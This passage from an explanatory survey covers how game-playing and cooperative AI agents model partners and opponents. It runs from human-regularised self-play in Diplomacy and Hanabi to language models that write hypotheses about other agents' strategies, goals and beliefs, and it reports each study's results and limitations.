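The same method did much worse with seven players, where equal players would average 14.3%. One DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human play, while one SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Two separately trained versions of DORA did no better against each other. The first scored 7.5% against six copies of the second, and the second scored 3.2% against six copies of the first. Each version had apparently learned a way of playing that works well as long as everyone else shares it.

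Learning from human games before self-play helped one program, but only with players of a similar kind. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots and 3.2% among six copies of DORA. Self-play can also move such a program away from human conventions, since the rewards give it no incentive to keep them.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a way of keeping it close, called piKL. A neural network first learns to imitate human players, which gives a policy τ called the anchor. The agent then chooses a policy π that maximises

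u(π) − λ D(π, τ)

Here u is the expected reward, given how the others play, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from the anchor. The number λ sets the price of departing from it. If Q(a) is the expected reward for action a, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ)

If people chose every action equally often, this would be the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ. The anchor adds information about what people usually do.

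Suppose people choose plan A 80% of the time and plan B 20%, and B would raise the agent's expected score by one percentage point. With λ = 0.1, the agent chooses B 22% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.001, it almost always chooses B. If A and B were equally good, the agent would match the human proportions at any λ. Ordinary self-play could settle on either plan, or on a third that people never use.

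*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) builds this formula into self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. The program treats λ as another player's type. Players with a high λ follow human habits closely, those with a low λ mostly pursue their own advantage, and the program plans for a mixture of the two. Its own λ is very low except in the first turn, so it plays to win, but it models the others as playing roughly like people.

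Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games.

| Program | What it knows about people | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor, with mostly habit-following players in training | 1 | 27% |
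| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor, with a wider mixture of players in training | 3 | 26% |
| BRBot | Best response to a copy of human play | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | Nothing | 32 | 13% |

The scores are uncertain by 3 or 4 points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot. But three expert players who reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which all judged a version of Diplodocus to be the strongest. In a separate test with a mixed group of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, while BRBot scored 18%. The researchers explain that copied players blunder more often than real ones, so a best response to them relies on mistakes that people don't make. Johanson and colleagues found the same weakness in poker, where best responses to a model did badly against other opponents.

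The anchor depends on having enough human games. DipNet, an earlier program from *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), learned from more than 150,000 of them, and few tasks have that many on record. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied the method to Hanabi, again keeping the anchor fixed so that the agent can't drift away from human conventions.

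*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) also uses Hanabi, in a standard test where agents play with programs that imitate people. Those programs were built from a large collection of human games, but the paper calls for training methods that can work with limited human data. It also acknowledges that the imitations still need checking in games with real people. This check matters because tests with simulated people overstated the advantage of the human model in Carroll's study.

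### Partners who want something else

In Overcooked and Hanabi, partners are assumed to want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which they don't. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, a person decides to cook only tomato soup. An agent trained by fictitious co-play ignores this, adds onions to the person's tomatoes, and makes a soup that wasn't ordered. Its practice partners had different conventions and skills, but all had learned from the same reward.

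In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) make differences in goals part of the task. In their version of level-based foraging, the items are apples, oranges and plums, and each agent gets a reward for only some of them. The agent therefore has to decide whether to work with its partner, and it sees a noisy signal of the partner's goals.

Their agent learns how to pursue each goal by imitating recorded behaviour, then learns by trial and error which goal to choose. It scored higher than the methods they compared it with, two of which also model the partner. The researchers also added a component that predicts the partner's actions, but this made less difference when the agent could observe more about its partner's goals. If the partner can state its goal, a designer may therefore have little need for a model that infers it.

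## Can language models supply the knowledge instead of the designer?

Most partners and opponents don't state their goals, so an agent needs hypotheses about them, which a language model could write instead of the designer. People have described a wide range of behaviour in text, from game strategies to household routines, and a model trained on that text starts a task with predictions about how others will act. Chinchilla used such predictions to win 201 points a match at rock-paper-scissors, and GPT-4o mini used them to guess which chore a person would do next.

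Researchers have given language models different amounts of the designer's work. Some language models write the hypotheses themselves, some match a partner to types the designer has described, and some fill in a model whose form the designer has fixed.

### Hypotheses in plain English

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that writes its hypotheses as sentences. It works as follows:

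1. The agent keeps a written record of what it has seen, done and earned.
2. A language model reads the record and proposes a strategy that the other player might be following, such as "always defect". It also sees the best earlier hypotheses, so it can refine them.
3. The language model predicts the other player's next behaviour separately under each of the leading hypotheses.
4. The agent compares each prediction with what happened and updates the hypothesis's value, V ← V + 0.3(r − V), where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one.
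5. When a value reaches 0.7, the agent plans around that hypothesis until the value drops below 0.7 again. If no hypothesis qualifies, it uses the newest one.

A hypothesis that starts at zero qualifies after four correct predictions in a row, which raise its value to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. A single wrong prediction disqualifies it, because even a value of 1 would fall to 0.4. This lets the agent react quickly when the other player changes strategy, but it also builds in an assumption that players are predictable. The best possible prediction of R226bot's next move is right only 60% of the time, so the value of a perfectly accurate hypothesis about it would average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. That is too low to qualify, so the agent would mostly plan around whichever hypothesis it wrote last. Bayesian updating doesn't have this problem, because it compares hypotheses with one another instead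 of with a fixed standard.

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in four games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments: a cooking game, a prisoner's dilemma, and versions of rock-paper-scissors for two and for eight players. Across 30 scenarios, the agent played with different programs whose strategies weren't described in its prompts. It did better than three other designs based on language models in most scenarios. They also compared it with reinforcement learning agents that had trained for more than a billion steps. They report in one place that it did better than these agents in three of the four environments, and in another that it did better in all four.

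The designers no longer wrote a list of types, but they still translated the game into text, chose which behaviour to predict, set the threshold, and wrote the program that finds paths around the map.

### Hypotheses as programs

A sentence such as "this player is aggressive" can be interpreted in different ways. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write each hypothesis as a short Python program that takes in a situation and returns an action. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts. To predict what someone will do at a crossing, we only need the rule "wait for the green light, then go", not their destination or beliefs. Their system, ROTE, therefore doesn't assume that people pursue goals, as theory-of-mind models do, or that a network must learn their behaviour from scratch.

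ROTE observes another agent and prompts a language model for many short programs that would explain its behaviour. It then weighs the programs by Bayes' rule. Each program predicts one action, and ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the rest. With five actions and an ε of 0.1, a correct prediction has a likelihood of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.025, a ratio of 36. If one program predicts nine of ten actions correctly and another predicts six, the odds in favour of the first are 36³, or about 47,000 to 1. ROTE runs the most probable programs and combines their predictions, weighted by probability.

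Because ε is above zero, one mistake can't eliminate a program. But if the language model wrote only wrong programs, ROTE can still become almost certain that one of them is right, as an agent with a hand-written list can.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where agents move coloured blocks, and in a household simulator where a robot helps with chores. They compared it with a network trained to copy behaviour, a language model that predicted actions directly, and a system that infers goals and beliefs. The copying network for the grid world learned from 900 recorded runs, while ROTE needed only the behaviour it had just observed. Jha and colleagues report that ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives and predicted human players in the grid world about as accurately as other people did.

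ROTE had an advantage with the grid world's artificial agents because the researchers had written them as small programs, such as one that patrols and one that looks for green blocks. The household robot was a better test because another language model controlled it. ROTE's language model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, has only 16 billion parameters, so these results don't depend on having the strongest model available.

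### Matching a partner to written descriptions

If the designer already has a list of types, a language model can judge which one a partner resembles. In *RECOLLAB*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) tried this with GPT-5 in Overcooked. They trained five partners with different habits by rewarding them for different jobs, such as filling pots or fetching plates, and trained a best response to each.

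In every game, the agent watches its partner for 20 of the 400 steps. A program summarises the partner's behaviour in up to 20 statistics, such as how long the partner stood near the serving window. GPT-5 receives these statistics in words, together with the typical values for each partner type, and names a type. The agent then switches to the matching policy for the rest of the game. The basic version is called CoLLAB. ReCoLLAB also gives GPT-5 the five most similar cases from a set of 50 labelled games per kitchen.

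The table shows how often each method identified the right type, followed by the average reward. The researchers fitted logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to the same statistics.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLLAB | 66%, 103 | 39%, 150 | 35%, 66 |
| ReCoLLAB | 92%, 121 | 77%, 182 | 96%, 146 |
| PLASTIC | 81%, 119 | 69%, 201 | 58%, 134 |
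| Logistic regression | 96%, 130 | 69%, 201 | 81%, 140 |
| Never adapts to the partner | –, 46 | –, 190 | –, 44 |
| Knows the type from the start | –, 188 | –, 272 | –, 188 |

With descriptions alone, GPT-5 did poorly. In two kitchens it was right less than 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The labelled examples helped a lot, but logistic regression scored higher than ReCoLLAB in two kitchens and almost as high in the third. In Asymmetric Advantages, even the agent that ignored its partner scored slightly higher than ReCoLLAB.

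Recognising the partner also didn't guarantee a good result. In the Coordination Ring, ReCoLLAB identified the partner's type correctly 96% of the time but still earned 42 points less than the agent that knew the type from the start. Part of this gap probably came from the first 20 steps, when ReCoLLAB used a policy meant for one particular type. Wallace and colleagues found that watching for longer lowered rewards, perhaps because the players got stuck in poor habits. When it watched for only five steps, its classification was close to guesswork.

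The designers supplied the types, the training partners, the best responses, the statistics and the examples. The language model only chose among five labels, and a much simpler method did this about as well.

### Filling in a structure

The designer can also fix the general form of the opponent model and let the language model supply its content. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) represents an opponent's decision as a graph, with arrows from what the opponent can observe to what it does. In one of the paper's games, five players each choose a number from 1 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 80% of the average wins.

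The graph starts with an arrow from every observation directly to the opponent's choice. After each round, GPT-4o writes an explanation of that choice, and a second prompt extracts a chain from the explanation with at most one intermediate step. For instance, the last round's average may affect the opponent's estimate of the next average, which affects the number it picks. The system merges intermediate steps that mean the same thing and keeps the two most frequent. GPT-4o then predicts the next choice by working through the graph one step at a time, using its reasoning from earlier correct predictions as examples.

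Cao and colleagues added these parts one by one and played against opponents that also used GPT-4o and reasoned step by step.

| Version | Average prediction error | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43% | 4% |
| With direct arrows | 30% | 19% |
| With intermediate steps | 27% | 51% |
| With rare steps removed | 27% | 54% |
| With examples of correct reasoning | 25% | 61% |

Even the arrows the designer drew before the first round reduced the error considerably. The differences between the last three rows could be due to chance, because each result comes from about 50 rounds. Across all opponent types, the full system won 53% of rounds, compared with 45% for the best alternative, which reasons about what the others expect.

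One model can use a graph built by another. When Cao and colleagues took a graph built by GPT-4o, along with its examples, and gave it to Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, Llama's win rate rose from 7% to 31%. But building the graph took about 97,000 tokens (pieces of text) a game, nearly four times as many as the best alternative, and using a finished graph still took 36,000.

GPT-4o may also have had an advantage in predicting opponents that ran on GPT-4o, because an agent that expects others to reason as it does will be right about copies of itself. These tests don't show how well the graphs would describe a person.

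### Rehearsing a negotiation

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by using a different model to imitate the opponent when both negotiators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one of their games, the seller has costs of 43 and the buyer can pay up to 63. Neither knows the other's limit, and the same pair negotiates repeatedly.

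Letting the agent read its earlier negotiations didn't help much on its own, and performance mostly stagnated over 20 negotiations between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the researchers added a procedure based on fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which a player assumes that its opponent will keep choosing each action as often as it has so far. One language model summarises the opponent's past behaviour and plays the opponent. Another proposes five different strategies and a message for each. The agent simulates the rest of the negotiation after each message and sends the one that led to the highest simulated reward.

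When the imitator is unsure how the opponent would respond, it is instructed to predict the response that suits the agent. The data-biased poker strategies described earlier instead assume the worst wherever they lack data. Optimism makes more sense here because a failed proposal usually does little harm and reveals something about the opponent.

The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in four roles each. Simulation beat the plain model in all 12 cases and every other method in 11, sometimes by a very small margin. Turning on the "thinking" mode of Claude and Qwen, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, lowered the average reward in four of eight cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that more thinking time is not enough for strategic reasoning. The gains came from a procedure the designers took from game theory, with the language models supplying the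 opponent's likely replies.

### Using a belief is easier than inferring it

A language model can win more without understanding its opponent. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used a game of hide-and-seek to measure winning and understanding separately. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose one of two places. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one otherwise, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The opponents were programs with known beliefs, so the researchers could check a model's predictions against the true probabilities.

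The hardest opponent in the main comparison reasons about how other agents learn. Against it, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged −4.9 points a match as seeker and −11.1 as hider. The 72-billion-parameter version did worse, averaging −13.0 and −16.1. Choosing at random would have averaged zero. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. As hider, GPT-OSS-20B chose correctly in 48% of rounds at low reasoning effort, 47% at medium and 48% at high.

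In the earlier experiment, language models learned to beat rock-paper-scissors programs sooner than people did, but those programs followed fixed patterns. The opponent here adapts to the model and can exploit its habits, which may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict.

Asking a model to name the opponent's strategy and predict its move before choosing also had mixed effects. It raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9 points a match. But it lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider when the opponent was a simple program that repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss.

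GPT-5.4 could use correct knowledge about its opponent well, but it couldn't reliably obtain that knowledge by watching the opponent. In the most informative test, it identified the better action in 67% of 54 decisions when it used its own estimate of what the opponent believed it would do next, and in 96% when it was given the opponent's true belief. In a separate test, its estimates of the opponent's belief were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%.

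This is one small game, and stronger models than GPT-5.4 and the others in these studies have since appeared, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what language models can do. But the differences by size and effort are a reason not to assume that a stronger model will infer other agents' beliefs better. Xie and colleagues found some improvement when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict opponents' probabilities without being told their type, although its predictions of the simplest learning opponent got worse.

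### The same training, different conventions

Two copies of a language model have the same expectations, so they might cooperate easily. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Collaboration Gap* with 32 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each of two agents saw a different half of a six-by-six maze. They could discuss it freely but had to agree on every move.

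Nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, even when the lone model also received the maze as two incomplete maps. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither revealed the mistake. This repeats the corridor problem, because human text contains both conventions and training on it doesn't settle which one a partner will use.

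These agents could talk, so they could agree on a convention. OpenAI's o3 often used its first message to define its coordinates and describe its half of the maze. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 out of 1 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second, partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also greatly improved the results of two weaker models that then continued without it. Davidson and colleagues suggest using a strong model to start a collaboration instead of saving it to rescue one.

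### Can a designer see what the model assumes?

A language model can also inherit a systematic mistake about people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024), Ryan Liu, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues asked models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to predict people's choices between gambles. The predictions were closer to what would maximise the average payoff than to what people chose. For example, many people prefer 30 for certain to an 80% chance of 40, but a model with this bias predicts that they will gamble, because the gamble is worth 32 on average. The models' inferences about people's preferences closely matched those that people make about one another, so the bias may come from the way people write about behaviour. Those models are now old, and newer ones may not share the bias.

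No designer wrote that assumption into the model. The researchers had to find it by comparing the model's predictions with a large record of human choices, because nobody could have seen it by reading billions of parameters. By contrast, anyone who reads the robot code in the earlier experiments can see that it assumes Boltzmann rationality, even if they can't tell how much harm this will do.

The hypotheses that a language model writes are easier to inspect than the model itself, but how much a designer can learn from them depends on how the agent uses them. ROTE's predictions come directly from its programs, so a designer who reads a program knows what it will predict in any situation. Hypothetical Minds and SOM pass their sentences and graphs back to a language model, which may interpret them in unexpected ways or rely on something else. Xie and colleagues caution that a model's stated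 prediction doesn't necessarily cause the action that follows. To test for this, they replaced true beliefs with shuffled ones, and GPT-5.4's choices got worse.

A designer can't tell from a program, however readable, which hypotheses the language model failed to propose. The designer can see that jaywalkers are missing from a hand-written list, but a language model writes a new list for each situation, so its omissions show up only in tests. The designer also has to repeat those tests after switching to a newer model. Assumptions inherited from a language model are therefore harder to inspect than coded ones, although a system that turns them into code before acting on them removes much of the added difficulty.
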